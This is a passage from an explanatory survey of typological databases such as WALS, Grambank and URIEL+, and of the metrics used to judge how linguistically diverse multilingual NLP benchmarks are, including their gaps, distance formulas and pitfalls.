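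This affects the WALS scores less directly, because each WALS chapter compares many languages on the same feature. But the choice of features could still skew the scores. Haspelmath and Comrie were two of the four editors of the original atlas, and a linguist who already knows that the "have" perfect is a European speciality has a reason to give it a chapter. If that happened often, European languages would score as rare partly because their unusual features were more likely to get a chapter. WALS also covers different languages for different features, with many gaps, so two languages' averages may be based on different sets of features.

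### Counting neighbours in Grambank

Scores that average one feature at a time do not quite test the claim about sparse regions, because a language could have a common value for every feature and still have a combination of values that no other language has. In *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023) designed a measure of "unusualness" that accounts for combinations. They used Grambank, which has far fewer gaps than WALS because its contributors fill in the same questionnaire for each language.

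Every feature was first turned into yes/no questions, and features and languages with more than 25% of answers missing were removed. This left 1,509 languages and 113 questions. A statistical model filled in the 4% of answers still missing, with an estimated error rate of 14%.

In principle, a language's unusualness is its surprisal, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of its complete set of answers. The difficulty is estimating *P*. With 113 yes/no questions there are 2¹¹³ possible grammars, about 10³⁴, and almost every real language has a set of answers that no other language shares. Counting identical grammars would therefore be useless. Skirgård and colleagues instead estimated *P* from how many similar languages exist:

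*P*ᵢ ∝ Σₗ exp(−*k* · *d*ᵢₗ)

Here *d*ᵢₗ is the share of questions on which languages *i* and *l* differ, and the sum runs over all the languages. The number *k* sets how quickly a language's contribution to the sum shrinks with distance. At the chosen value, *k* = 15, a language that differs on 10% of the questions adds 0.22, and one that differs on 20% adds 0.05. An average pair of languages differs on about 35%, which adds about 0.006. A language that differs on 10% therefore counts as much as roughly 40 average languages, so a high score means a language has few close neighbours.

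The choice of *k* is a matter of judgement. Most languages look ordinary with a small *k* and unusual with a large one. Skirgård and colleagues tried eight values and chose the one that put the fewest languages at either extreme.

Unusualness is high in Europe and northern Africa, intermediate in southern Africa and low in Southeast Asia. Skirgård and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about English, because they report high scores for its region but do not single it out. The languages they name are isolates, which have no known relatives, such as Movima in Bolivia and Hadza in Tanzania. Isolates are 4% of the languages in Grambank but 19% of the most unusual ones.

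Ancestry explains much of this pattern. Related languages tend to be near each other in feature space, so a language with hundreds of relatives usually has close neighbours, while an isolate has no relatives that could be neighbours. A model that used only family relationships and location accounted for about 75% of the variation in unusualness. A language can therefore be unusual because its relatives died out, even if its grammar is no harder to learn or process than any other.

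Members of large families can also score high, and Skirgård and colleagues found that those that do tend to be at the geographic edge of their family's expansion. Northwestern Europe is at the western edge of Indo-European, which may partly explain why its languages score high despite having so many relatives. This result is the best support for the sparse-region claim because it comes from a different database and a measure that counts neighbours directly. However, it applies only to northwestern Europe, and a dataset with Hindi, Swahili and Indonesian includes languages from outside that region.

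## Choosing a typological database

Gaps in WALS kept most languages out of Comrie's ranking, while Skirgård and colleagues could include far more by using Grambank. Anyone auditing a dataset's languages also has to choose a database first, because it limits which languages and features the audit can consider.

WALS has gaps because each chapter covers its own selection of languages, whereas Grambank's coders answer the same questionnaire for every language, as far as published grammars allow. URIEL merges WALS with other collections, such as PHOIBLE for speech sounds, and converts them into yes/no features, which programmers read through the software lang2vec. URIEL+, its 2024 successor, adds more sources, including Grambank.

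The table combines counts from several sources. O'Horan, Berzak and colleagues (2016) counted URIEL's features in *Survey on the Use of Typological Information in Natural Language Processing*. Amirzadeh, Jafari and colleagues found in *data2lang2vec* that only 28.9% of the cells in lang2vec have values. The URIEL+ figures come from Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024), in *URIEL+*. Skirgård and colleagues calculated how much of WALS and Grambank is empty.

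| Database | Features | Languages | Empty cells | Domains | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALS | 192 | about 2,680 | 84% | grammar, sounds, some vocabulary | looking up one feature and how common its values are |
| URIEL with lang2vec | 284 | 4,005 | 71% | syntax, sounds | reproducing older NLP studies |
| URIEL+ | 800 | 4,366 with typological data | 87% | syntax, word structure, sounds | comparing languages that no single source covers |
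| Grambank | 195 | 2,467 | 24% | grammar only | checking which grammatical values a set covers |

The shares of empty cells are not strictly comparable. The 87% for URIEL+ apparently counts all 8,071 of its languages, including thousands with no typological data. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng et al., 2026) uses a version with 4,555 languages, and the paper's counts imply that about 76% of its cells are empty. WALS also has cells that cannot be filled. *The Role of Typological Feature Prediction in NLP and Linguistics* (Bjerva, 2024) gives the example of a feature about nasal vowels in West Africa, which has no values for languages elsewhere.

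### Gaps fall mostly on little-studied languages

On average, a language in WALS has values for about 31 of the 192 features, but each of Comrie's 115 languages has at least 100. The result of an audit that skips empty cells therefore depends mainly on the set's best-studied languages. Suppose a set contains English, Finnish and a language of New Guinea with 20 recorded features. If the New Guinea language has rare values among the other 172 features, the audit will miss them, and the set will look more ordinary than it is.

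Grambank has far fewer gaps, but they are not random either. Coders enter a question mark when a grammar lacks the information to answer a question, so thinly described languages tend to have more gaps. In *Overlooked Data in Typological Databases*, Lesage, Haynie and colleagues used the coded values and the coders' comments to estimate how fully linguists have described each language.

*A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of the 4,005 languages in URIEL have no typological data. Syntactic data is missing for 43% of the languages, sound inventories for 63%, and other sound features for 73%. Even Arabic had no syntactic data until Khan and colleagues added some in URIEL+.

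### How URIEL turns gaps into distances

Many NLP studies use URIEL only for its ready-made distances between languages, which run from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The documentation left the method unclear, so Toossi and colleagues tried several on all 16 million language pairs. One formula reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (2/π) · arccos( *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖) )

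Here *u* and *v* are the two languages' rows of 1s ("yes") and 0s ("no"), and the formula measures the angle between them. To match URIEL's numbers, Toossi and colleagues had to replace each missing value with 0 and each completely empty row with all 1s.

A missing value therefore counts as a "no". If two languages have identical grammars with four "yes" features, but linguists have recorded all four for one language and only two for the other, the distance between them is 0.50. For comparison, the syntactic distance between English and French in URIEL is 0.46. Two languages with no data at all get a distance of 0, as if their grammars were the same.

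Khan and colleagues give the example of Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language. The syntactic distance between them is 0.71 in URIEL and 0.00 in URIEL+. URIEL+ gives no distance for pairs without any shared data. It also reports a confidence score, based partly on how complete the two languages' data are. This part is one minus the average share of missing values, so it can mislead. Two languages that are each missing half their values get 0.5 on it even if linguists recorded mostly different features for them.

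Khan and colleagues also compared URIEL and URIEL+ distances with a measure designed by linguists, for 20 pairs of Indigenous languages of Central and South America. The rank correlation with that measure was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+, and the difference was not statistically significant. This weak agreement is a good reason to look at the languages' features as well as the distances between them.

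### Copied values

lang2vec can also return a version of URIEL without gaps. Samardžić and colleagues (2024), in *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity in Multilingual NLP Data Sets*, explain that the software fills a gap with the value of the closest language, and that this applies to roughly 40% of the values it returns. Toossi and colleagues could not reproduce the filled-in values, because URIEL's developers left the details for a later article.

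Copying missing values from related languages works badly for languages that differ from their relatives. Kannada, for example, has lost the distinction between inclusive and exclusive "we". If a database had no value for this feature in Kannada, and a program copied one from a relative that still has the distinction, Kannada would appear to have it too. Copying also makes related languages look more alike than they are, so an audit will underestimate the variety within a family.

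URIEL+ offers three methods for filling in missing values that have published tests. Khan and colleagues hid 20% of the known values and checked how well each method recovered them. SoftImpute, which looks for broad patterns across the whole table, did best. It recovered 89% of the hidden values correctly, but only 73% of the "yes" values. Rare features have mostly "no" values, so an audit that relies on this method may report that a set of languages lacks a feature it has.

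### Features that imply each other

WALS feature 81A gives the order of subject, object and verb, and feature 83A gives the order of object and verb. O'Horan and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the first can deduce the second. English and Japanese differ on both, so an average over all features counts one difference in word order twice.

Splitting features into yes/no questions adds more overlap. Feature 81A has seven values, including "no dominant order". If it is split into seven questions, a "yes" to one means a "no" to the other six, and any two languages with different values differ on two questions. Khan and colleagues merged equivalent features in URIEL+ but kept pairs in which only one feature implies the other. For example, URIEL+ keeps one feature for a separate article word before the noun and another for "prenominal articles", though any language with the first also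 has the second.

Skirgård and colleagues removed nearly all strict logical dependencies between features from the Grambank data they analysed, which makes that data a safer basis for averages. With WALS or URIEL+, an auditor should keep one feature from each logically linked group. Features linked only by a tendency can all be kept. For example, languages with prepositions usually put the possessor after the noun, but Ponti and colleagues note that Norwegian has prepositions and puts the possessor before the noun, so the two features are separate facts even though one helps to predict the other.

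### Missing domains

lang2vec has no morphological features, meaning features about how words are built from parts. Samardžić and colleagues consider this a serious omission because NLP systems are known to struggle with languages whose words have many forms. A team using lang2vec could not check whether its benchmark includes languages with very long, complex words, such as Kalaallisut. URIEL+ adds 133 morphological features.

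Grambank has no features about sounds, so it cannot show whether a speech dataset includes languages with tones or unusual vowels. URIEL+ covers sounds, but 607 of its 800 features concern grammar, so a distance computed from all of them mostly reflects grammar. URIEL and the first version of URIEL+ have no features for writing systems, but *Simple Additions, Substantial Gains* (Shipton, Ng and colleagues, 2026) has since added them for 7,488 languages.

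### Variation within a language

WALS and Grambank often disagree about the same language. *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP* (Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva, 2023) compares a few features across the two. The databases agree for 80% of languages on the order of noun and adjective, but for only 20% on reduplication. They agree for 58% on the order of subject, object and verb, or 98% if Grambank's possible orders only have to include the main order in WALS. Much of the word-order disagreement therefore arises because WALS records a language's dominant order, while Grambank records which orders the language allows.

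Neither approach shows how often speakers use each option. O'Horan and colleagues note that WALS gives only the dominant order for French, noun before adjective, although some adjectives come before the noun. Baylor and colleagues counted both orders in Universal Dependencies treebanks. The noun came first 34% of the time in one collection of spoken French and 72% of the time in a collection that includes medical texts and news.

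They propose replacing such categories with proportions, an approach linguists call gradient typology. *Multilingual Gradient Word-Order Typology from Universal Dependencies* (2024) presents a first dataset of this kind, which covers fewer than 100 languages and a limited number of features. It can include only languages that have treebanks, so it inherits their skew.

Proportions also depend on the texts. In five English treebanks, the noun comes before the adjective in only 1% or 2% of cases, but in a sixth it does so in 31%. The sixth consists of questions about flights and has many dates such as "April twelfth", where the annotators treated "twelfth" as an adjective. A proportion from a single treebank may reflect its texts more than the language.

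Some typologists also think both methods are useful. A contributor to their mailing list argued in *Reporting cross-linguistic frequencies* (2025) that work based on published grammars remains worthwhile alongside work based on texts, because languages can be compared at several levels of detail. For an audit, categories are enough to show which patterns a set includes, but proportions are more useful for explaining why a system does better on one language than another.

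### Filling gaps with language models

Researchers were predicting missing values long before large language models. Bjerva, Salesky and colleagues (2020), in *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task*, ran a competition to predict values in WALS. For each of six genera, they removed from the training data all languages in the genus or within 1,000 km of it. The best system was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the genus, while always guessing the most common value was right 37% to 58% of the time. Bjerva later put the best accuracy on difficult features, such as rare combinations, at about 65%. Prediction therefore works worst for the unusual languages that an audit most needs to describe correctly.

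In 2026, Wang and colleagues hid 1,200 known URIEL+ values from three language models and tested the models on them. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over "yes" and "no", and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 0.65 |
| SoftImpute | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, given only the language's name, family and region | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5, also given related features and values from nearby languages | 0.90 |
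| Llama-3.1-70B, given related features and values from relatives and nearby languages | 0.91 |

The models contain little information about these languages, but they use evidence from neighbouring languages better than older methods do. People who saw the same evidence scored 0.99 on a subset of 180 values, against 0.92 for Llama. The annotators also judged that 20.9% of Llama's explanations contradicted the evidence, although they often disagreed about which ones.

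Llama was right every time it reported high confidence, which it did for 41% of the subset, and right 64% of the time when it reported low confidence. But Wang and colleagues tested only values that linguists had already recorded. Missing values may be harder to predict, and the method cannot work where neighbouring languages also have no data.

Another approach is to have a model read a grammar, as Grambank's coders do. In *A RAG Approach for Typological Database Completion*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2026) gave a GPT-4o model the relevant pages of grammar books for five languages. Its answers matched Grambank for 51% to 70% of the features, depending on the language. The most common error was to mark an absent feature as present, probably because grammars seldom list what a language lacks. Where the human coder had entered a question mark, the model gave a definite value 47% of the time.

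GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones make similar mistakes. In *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches grammars and cites its evidence, and tested it with several small and mid-sized models on 25 languages. In Ik, a language of Uganda, it coded the past tense as absent because the language expresses it with a combination of markers. In Japhug, spoken in China, it searched for nouns derived from verbs and missed the right section, which calls them "object participles". Some other mismatches with Grambank may not be errors, because for several languages the agent read a newer grammar than Grambank's coders did. For Kalamang, the coders used a 2016 sketch and the agent used a full grammar from 2022. Yang and colleagues conclude that experts still need to check the results.

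#### Marking predicted values

Anyone who fills gaps in a database should label the new values as predicted, because readers can't otherwise tell them from observed ones. The 2026 extension of URIEL+ by Shipton and colleagues passes values down family trees to 26,449 languages and dialects, more than ten times as many as Grambank describes. An audit that treated these values as observed would be circular, because it would find similarities between related languages that the method itself had created.

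A simple scheme labels each value as observed, predicted, unknown or not applicable. An auditor can then report the share of predicted values for each language and run the audit with and without them to see whether the conclusion depends on the predictions.

### Which database for which purpose

Grambank is the best starting point for most text benchmarks, but other purposes call for different sources. Ploeger and colleagues used Grambank to check which feature values the 110 papers on "typologically diverse" languages cover.

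| Purpose | Start with | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find grammatical values that a text benchmark misses | Grambank | Leave gaps empty and list any languages without an entry |
| Audit a speech dataset | the sound features of URIEL+, or WALS chapters on sounds | Count how many of the dataset's languages have data |
| Find out how common one value is worldwide | the WALS chapter on that feature | Check which languages the chapter covers |
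| Compare languages that Grambank lacks | observed values in URIEL+ | State how many features each pair shares |
| Reproduce an older NLP result | URIEL with lang2vec | Distrust distances for poorly documented languages |
| Relate scores to word order | proportions from Universal Dependencies | Compare similar kinds of text |
| Describe a language that no database covers | a published grammar, with a language model to find passages | Have a linguist check each value, and label any predictions |

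## Measuring what a set of languages covers

Once a team has chosen a database, it can calculate how much of the world's grammatical variety a set of languages covers. In the best-known calculation in NLP, Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 feature values in WALS (48%) occur only in languages with little data. A developer who trained and tested only on languages with plenty of data would seem to miss almost half of the feature values.

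### The count of missing values

Joshi and colleagues call a value "ignored" if none of the 53 languages in classes 3 to 5 has it. On average, a WALS feature has 5.93 values, of which 2.86 are ignored. The order of object and verb, which WALS records for 1,321 languages, has no ignored values. The four features with the most have 21 to 23 each and together account for 89 of the 549 ignored values. WALS records each of these four features for fewer than 50 languages.

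All four come from Dryer's chapter *Position of Negative Morpheme With Respect to Subject, Object, and Verb*, which divides the placement of negative words among 25 maps. These maps make up 13% of the features in WALS. The worst of the four, map 144E, covers languages with subject–verb–object order and more than one way to make a clause negative. In Luo, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the word for "not" can come before the subject or between the subject and the verb. The map distinguishes so many such combinations that it has more than 23 values for only 38 languages. Double negation has separate maps, including 144F, another of the four.

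Map 144C, on languages whose word order changes in negative clauses, is just as fine-grained, with 17 values for 28 languages. Fourteen of those values describe one language each, and the count gives each of them the same weight as a value that hundreds of languages share. Some maps also overlap. Map 144B sorts the word orders on map 144A into broader groups, so one missing pattern can count as two missing values.

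The comparison is also lopsided because it sets 53 languages against 2,432, and any small group will lack some values found in a much larger one. It would be more useful to know how many values 53 random languages would miss. Joshi and colleagues do not report this, but Dryer's figures for map 144A, which sorts 1,190 languages into 21 values, allow a rough estimate. If *n* languages have a value, the chance that a random draw of 53 languages from the map misses it is about (1 − 53/1190)ⁿ, which is 96% for a value with one language, 63% for a value with ten and 1% for a value with a hundred. Adding the chances for all 21 values gives about nine missed values, or 43%.

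That is close to the 48% in the original count, although one map cannot represent all 192 features. A random draw does even worse on map 144E. Of 53 languages drawn at random from the 2,485 in the classification, on average fewer than one would be among the 38 on the map, whereas the well-resourced languages include at least two, Dutch and German. Much of the 549 therefore reflects how finely WALS divides rare patterns and how few languages have good data, so the total is weak evidence about whether the well-resourced languages are unusual.

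In another respect, the count is too lenient, because it treats a value as covered even if only one language has it. Hungarian, in class 4, is the only language on map 144C that allows both subject–verb–object and subject–object–verb order in positive clauses but uses subject–verb–object in negative ones, with the word for "not" directly before the verb. A benchmark without Hungarian would lack that value, and most benchmarks use far fewer than 53 languages.

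Joshi and colleagues also looked for signs that ignored values cause errors, using published error rates for a task in which a system must find the translation of an English sentence.

| Language | Ignored values | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 9 | 60.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 45.6% |
| Kabyle | 8 | 39.1% |
| Breton | 7 | 83.5% |

They contrast Amharic with its relative Arabic, which has no ignored values and an error rate of 7.8%. But Arabic has no ignored values by definition, because it is one of the well-resourced languages, and it has far more training text than Amharic. Among the four languages in the table, Breton has the fewest ignored values and the most errors.

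### Feature value inclusion

Benchmarks cannot be compared by counting their languages in each resource class. Counting the total number of languages doesn't work either because, as Uppadhyay and colleagues point out, two test suites of 20 languages can differ greatly in the range they cover.

Feature value inclusion is the simplest measure that uses grammar directly. Miestamo and colleagues defined it for a single feature, under the name saturation, as the share of the feature's possible values that occur in the sample. Averaging over features gives a score for the whole set *L*:

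FVI(*L*) = (1/*d*) · Σ_f (number of values of *f* found in *L*) / (number of possible values of *f*)

Here *d* is the number of features. The table applies the formula to English, Japanese, Swahili and Kalaallisut, with five of their WALS features.

| Feature | Values found | Possible values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of subject, verb and object | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Prefixes or suffixes | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
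| Reduplication | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Evidentials | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Inclusive and exclusive "we" (yes or no) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.56 |

This measure is especially useful because an auditor can list the missing values by name. This set lacks a language with direct evidentials and one with two words for "we".

The score is easy to misread because even a single fully described language scores 0.50. Ploeger and colleagues' 2026 framework turns Grambank into 209 yes/no features, and any language with a recorded answer for a feature supplies one of its two values. The 20 languages that appear most often in papers claiming typological diversity score 0.94, which means they all have the same value for about 25 of the features.

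Two published scores for the same dataset can also differ because the papers define the score differently. Ploeger and colleagues gave TyDi QA 0.76 in 2024 and 0.883 in 2026. According to the earlier paper's text, a feature counts only if all its values are present, whereas the later formula gives half a point if one of two is. Converting the later score to the stricter rule (2 × 0.883 − 1) gives 0.77, so the definition probably explains nearly all of the difference. XCOPA's two scores, 0.75 and 0.873, fit the same explanation. The 2026 paper also describes inclusion as the percentage of languages that have a feature, but its formula counts values, and anyone reimplementing it should follow the formula.

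Inclusion depends heavily on the number of languages. If 5% of the world's languages have a given feature value, a random sample of 11 languages has a 57% chance of missing it, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance and a sample of 40 has a 13% chance. Miestamo and colleagues likewise call the coverage of rare features in small samples quite random. In the 110 papers of the 2024 survey, inclusion rose with the number of languages and flattened at around 40. It is therefore almost useless for ranking large sets, such as FLORES-200, which scores 0.988, and Universal Dependencies, which scores 0.985.

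Inclusion is also calculated one feature at a time. A verb-final language with postpositions and a verb-initial language with prepositions cover both values of both features, but a system tested only on those two could still fail on Persian, which puts the verb last but has prepositions. Ploeger and colleagues compared whole grammars by plotting the languages of Grambank on a two-dimensional map, with similar languages close together. Of the 110 papers, even the one with the highest inclusion had many languages in one corner of the map and hardly any in another.

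### The typology index

One language is enough to include a value. Suppose five languages answer a yes/no question with 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and five others with 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Both sets have full inclusion, but the first tests "no" on a single language. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread:

*H*(*f*) = −*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of languages for which the answer is "yes", leaving out languages without an answer. Entropy is 0 if the answer is the same for all the languages and 1 if they split evenly between "yes" and "no". The first set has *p* = 0.8 and an entropy of 0.72, and the second has *p* = 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97.

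The typology index is the average entropy over all features. *XCOPA* (2020) introduced it, and *XTREME-R* (2021) describes it as covering 103 features from URIEL. Ploeger and colleagues object that *XCOPA* never names the 103 features, so nobody can reproduce the index exactly, and that URIEL's features overlap, so the index counts some information more than once. They calculate entropy from Grambank instead.

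The index is highest when a benchmark's languages are split evenly across a feature's values, whatever the proportions among the world's languages. If 95% of the world's languages share a value, a benchmark with the same proportion gets an entropy of 0.29 on that feature, while one split half and half gets 1. Some real features are even more skewed. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on features from Grambank, including whether a language has demonstrative classifiers, which are markers on words like "this" that show what kind of thing the noun refers to. Of the 186 languages with an answer, 180 lack them, so the entropy is 0.21.

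Whether an even split is desirable depends on what the benchmark is for. Including ten languages with demonstrative classifiers instead of one would give a much more reliable test of whether a system can handle these classifiers, but it would distort the average, as in any variety sample.

Random samples give a baseline for entropy scores. Ploeger and colleagues drew sets of 20 languages at random from Grambank, and the sets' entropy averaged 0.68. The 20 most commonly used languages scored 0.65, and 20 languages that an algorithm chose to be as different as possible scored 0.86. Random sets roughly follow the proportions in Grambank, so a set that scores far above 0.68 departs from those proportions.

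Small sets of languages get lower entropy scores by chance alone. If the world's languages split evenly on a feature, 7 languages drawn at random would have an average entropy of 0.89 on it, and 80 would have 0.99. On Grambank's features, Universal Dependencies scores 0.68 with 80 languages and TyDi QA scores 0.63 with 7. That gap of 0.05 is smaller than the 0.10 difference due to set size in the example, so it is no evidence that Universal Dependencies has the better mix. TyDi QA has 11 languages, but Grambank describes only 7 of them well enough to count.

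XTREME-R also reports a family index, the number of families divided by the number of languages. XCOPA, with 11 languages from 11 families, gets the maximum of 1. Adding a second Bantu language would lower its score, even if that language had typological feature values the set lacked. The index falls as more languages share a family, so it penalises almost every large dataset.

### Mean pairwise distance

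A third approach compares the languages with one another. For each pair, it calculates how far apart their rows of features are, and then it averages over all pairs. The difficulty is that many pairs lack some features. The 2026 framework uses a distance with a correction for this:

dist(*l*, *m*) = √( (*d*/*s*) · Σ_f (*l*_f − *m*_f)² )

The sum runs over the *s* features that the database records for both languages, and *d* is the total number of features. Suppose there are ten yes/no features, the database records eight of them for both languages, and the languages differ on two of those eight. The sum is 2, the correction *d*/*s* is 10/8, and the distance is √2.5 = 1.58. Without the correction it would be √2 = 1.41, as if the languages agreed on the two unknown features.

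The correction assumes that two languages differ as often on the unknown features as on the known ones, which is risky when few features are known. If the database had only two of the ten features for both languages, and the languages differed on one, the distance would be √5 = 2.24, based on a single difference. Ploeger and colleagues therefore drop languages with more than 25% of their values missing. After also excluding languages that are not in Grambank, they keep only 105 of the 195 languages they count in FLORES-200.

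Distances from different tools are on different scales. In 2024, Ploeger and colleagues used lang2vec's ready-made distances, which put Danish 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The software tool *emb-diversity* (2026) calculates its own distances from lang2vec's filled-in features. Its average for Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German is 0.079, less than the 0.22 between Danish and Norwegian in the ready-made distances. Its average for Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba is 0.375. The distances in the 2026 framework run from 0 for the closest pair in Grambank to 1 for the furthest, and 20 random languages average 0.75. Readers therefore can't interpret a score of 0.6 unless its author names the features and the distance measure.

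Averaging over pairs also hides how the languages are arranged. Ten languages might form two groups of five, such as five Germanic and five Bantu languages, with distances of 0.1 within each group and 0.8 between the groups. Their mean distance is 0.49. Ten languages that are all 0.49 from one another have the same mean but are much more varied.

The Vendi score, which *emb-diversity* also reports, separates the two cases by estimating the effective number of distinct languages in a set. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix divided by the number of languages. With similarity defined as one minus distance, the two groups together score 2.9 and the ten evenly spaced languages score 5.2. In the tool's example, the four Germanic languages score 1.3 and the mixed set scores 2.4. Graph entropy, another of the tool's measures, barely distinguishes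 these last two sets, at 4.0 and 4.3.

A small set of languages can have a high mean distance. Among the 110 papers that claim typological diversity, the set with the highest mean had three languages: North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. Removing a language that resembles the others raises the mean, even though the benchmark then tests less.

A set of languages can have a lower mean distance than another set but higher inclusion. The question-answering benchmark MKQA has 25 languages and a mean distance of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for TyDi QA, which has 11 languages. MKQA's mean is lowered by near-duplicates, such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, or Spanish and Portuguese. But MKQA covers more values, with an inclusion of 0.89 on the 2024 definition, compared with 0.76 for TyDi QA. Its average score is still more likely to reflect a few groups of similar languages.

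### Comparing with a reference sample

None of these measures asks how common a value should be. Samardžić and colleagues proposed one that does, by comparing a dataset with a reference sample. They sort the languages of each set into bins, for example by word length, and multiply the counts of the smaller set so that both sets have the same total. The score is a version of the Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets overlap:

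*J*(*A*, *B*) = Σⱼ min(*a*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ) / Σⱼ max(*a*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the numbers of languages in bin *j* in the two sets. Suppose a benchmark has six languages with short words, three with medium words and one with long words, and the reference has three, four and three. The smaller numbers in each bin are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7, and the larger ones are 6, 4 and 3, which add up to 13. The score is 7/13, or 0.54, even though seven of the ten languages match.

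Unlike a single entropy figure, the calculation also shows where the mismatch lies. In this case, the set has three too many short-word languages and two too few long-word languages.

But a close match to a reference does not always mean good coverage. The table shows scores for three sets of five languages on one yes/no feature, measured against a reference in which four out of five languages have the value "yes".

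| Answers in the set | Inclusion | Entropy | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The set that never tests "no" scores higher than the one that tests it on three languages because its proportions are closer to the reference. For the same reason, a team can raise its score by deleting languages. Samardžić and colleagues suggest improving one dataset partly by removing randomly chosen languages with short words. That could make an average more representative, but it would not reveal more failures.

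Measured coverage depends on the reference set. Samardžić and colleagues use a list of 100 languages that the editors of WALS chose to cover as many families and regions as possible, as a guide for the atlas's authors. TeDDi, a collection of texts, covers 89 of them. Its texts come from sources such as film subtitles, Bible translations and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its makers transcribed some by hand from printed grammars. The 89 languages belong to 51 families, far more than 89 randomly chosen languages would, so a dataset can match TeDDi without matching the proportions of the world's languages.

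The WALS editors also made a longer list of 200 languages on the same principle. *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* found that this longer list has significantly too many languages from Eurasia and too few from South America and New Guinea. The shorter list may have a similar skew, and a dataset heavy in Eurasian languages would then score better than it should.

### Scores for nine datasets

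Samardžić and colleagues scored TeDDi and nine widely used datasets. These include Bible 100, a collection of Bible translations, and the Wikipedia training data of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google. They also include XTREME, the predecessor of XTREME-R, and XGLUE, a similar collection of tasks. XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD tests question answering, both with items translated from English.

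| Dataset | Languages | Families | Typology index, syntax | Jaccard, syntax | Jaccard, word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible 100 | 103 | 30 | 0.649 | 0.811 | 0.534 |
| TyDi QA | 11 | 10 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.525 |
| XTREME | 40 | 14 | 0.612 | 0.775 | 0.457 |
| XCOPA | 11 | 11 | 0.586 | 0.737 | 0.608 |
| Universal Dependencies | 106 | 20 | 0.567 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| mBERT training data | 97 | 15 | 0.559 | 0.710 | 0.603 |
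| XNLI | 15 | 7 | 0.557 | 0.711 | 0.598 |
| XQuAD | 12 | 6 | 0.523 | 0.680 | 0.588 |
| XGLUE | 19 | 7 | 0.517 | 0.674 | 0.504 |
| TeDDi | 89 | 51 | 0.706 | – | – |

mBERT's 97 languages are less syntactically diverse than the 11 in XCOPA or the 11 in TyDi QA. Google took the 100 languages with the largest Wikipedias and added Thai and Mongolian, so the set contains many similar languages. Its typology index is almost the same as that of XNLI's 15 languages. The index tends to be lower for small sets, so mBERT's larger set does not put it at a disadvantage in the comparison with XCOPA.

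mBERT and XCOPA differ by only 0.027 on both syntactic measures. The scores also use the version of lang2vec that fills missing values with copied ones, which could lower the score of a set with many related languages, such as mBERT's.

The two syntactic measures rank the datasets in almost the same order. Samardžić and colleagues take this as a validation of both, because the two calculations are so different. The agreement shows that the choice between entropy and the Jaccard score matters little for these nine datasets. It doesn't show that either ranking is right, because both calculations use the same 103 features and the same copied values, so an error in the data would affect both.

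The rankings change in the last column of the table, which shows word length. Universal Dependencies ranks in the middle on syntax but has the best score on word length, and XTREME drops from near the top to last place. A team that reported only syntactic diversity would miss this.

### Word length as a stand-in for morphology

Word length is in the table because lang2vec has no features about how words are built. Samardžić and colleagues reasoned that languages that pack more grammar into each word will have longer words, and that a program can measure word length in any language with some text. A sample of 500 words is enough, since ranking languages by average word length in samples of that size correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from much longer texts. The correlation was only 0.84 for another common text statistic, the ratio of different words to total words.

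Average word length had a correlation of 0.69 with morphological complexity, which was scored from 0 to 1 using 26 WALS features such as the number of cases and the marking of tense. Only 28 of the languages in the study's table had values for all 26 features.

| Language | Average word length in characters | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.20 | 0.21 |
| Hebrew | 3.94 | 0.54 |
| English | 4.18 | 0.42 |
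| Lavukaleve (Solomon Islands) | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 6.07 | 0.76 |
| Imbabura Quichua (Ecuador) | 8.18 | 0.71 |
| Chukchi (Siberia) | 8.45 | 0.50 |

The extremes are mostly where one would expect, with large exceptions. Turkish is the most complex of the 28 languages but has much shorter words than Chukchi, which is only in the middle for complexity. Hebrew is more complex than English but has shorter words, probably in part because Hebrew writing leaves out most vowels. Average word length also depends on the kind of text, as Ploeger and colleagues object, so a language can fall into different bins depending on whether its sample comes from subtitles or the Bible.

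Writing systems cause a larger problem, because a word's length depends on the script. The Mandarin word for "us" has two characters in Chinese script but five letters in Pinyin, which uses the Latin alphabet. Samardžić and colleagues kept the original scripts in their main results, arguing that NLP systems have to process text as people write it. They then recalculated the scores with longer word lengths for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. XNLI's word-length score rose from 0.598 to 0.704, which moved it from fourth place to first.

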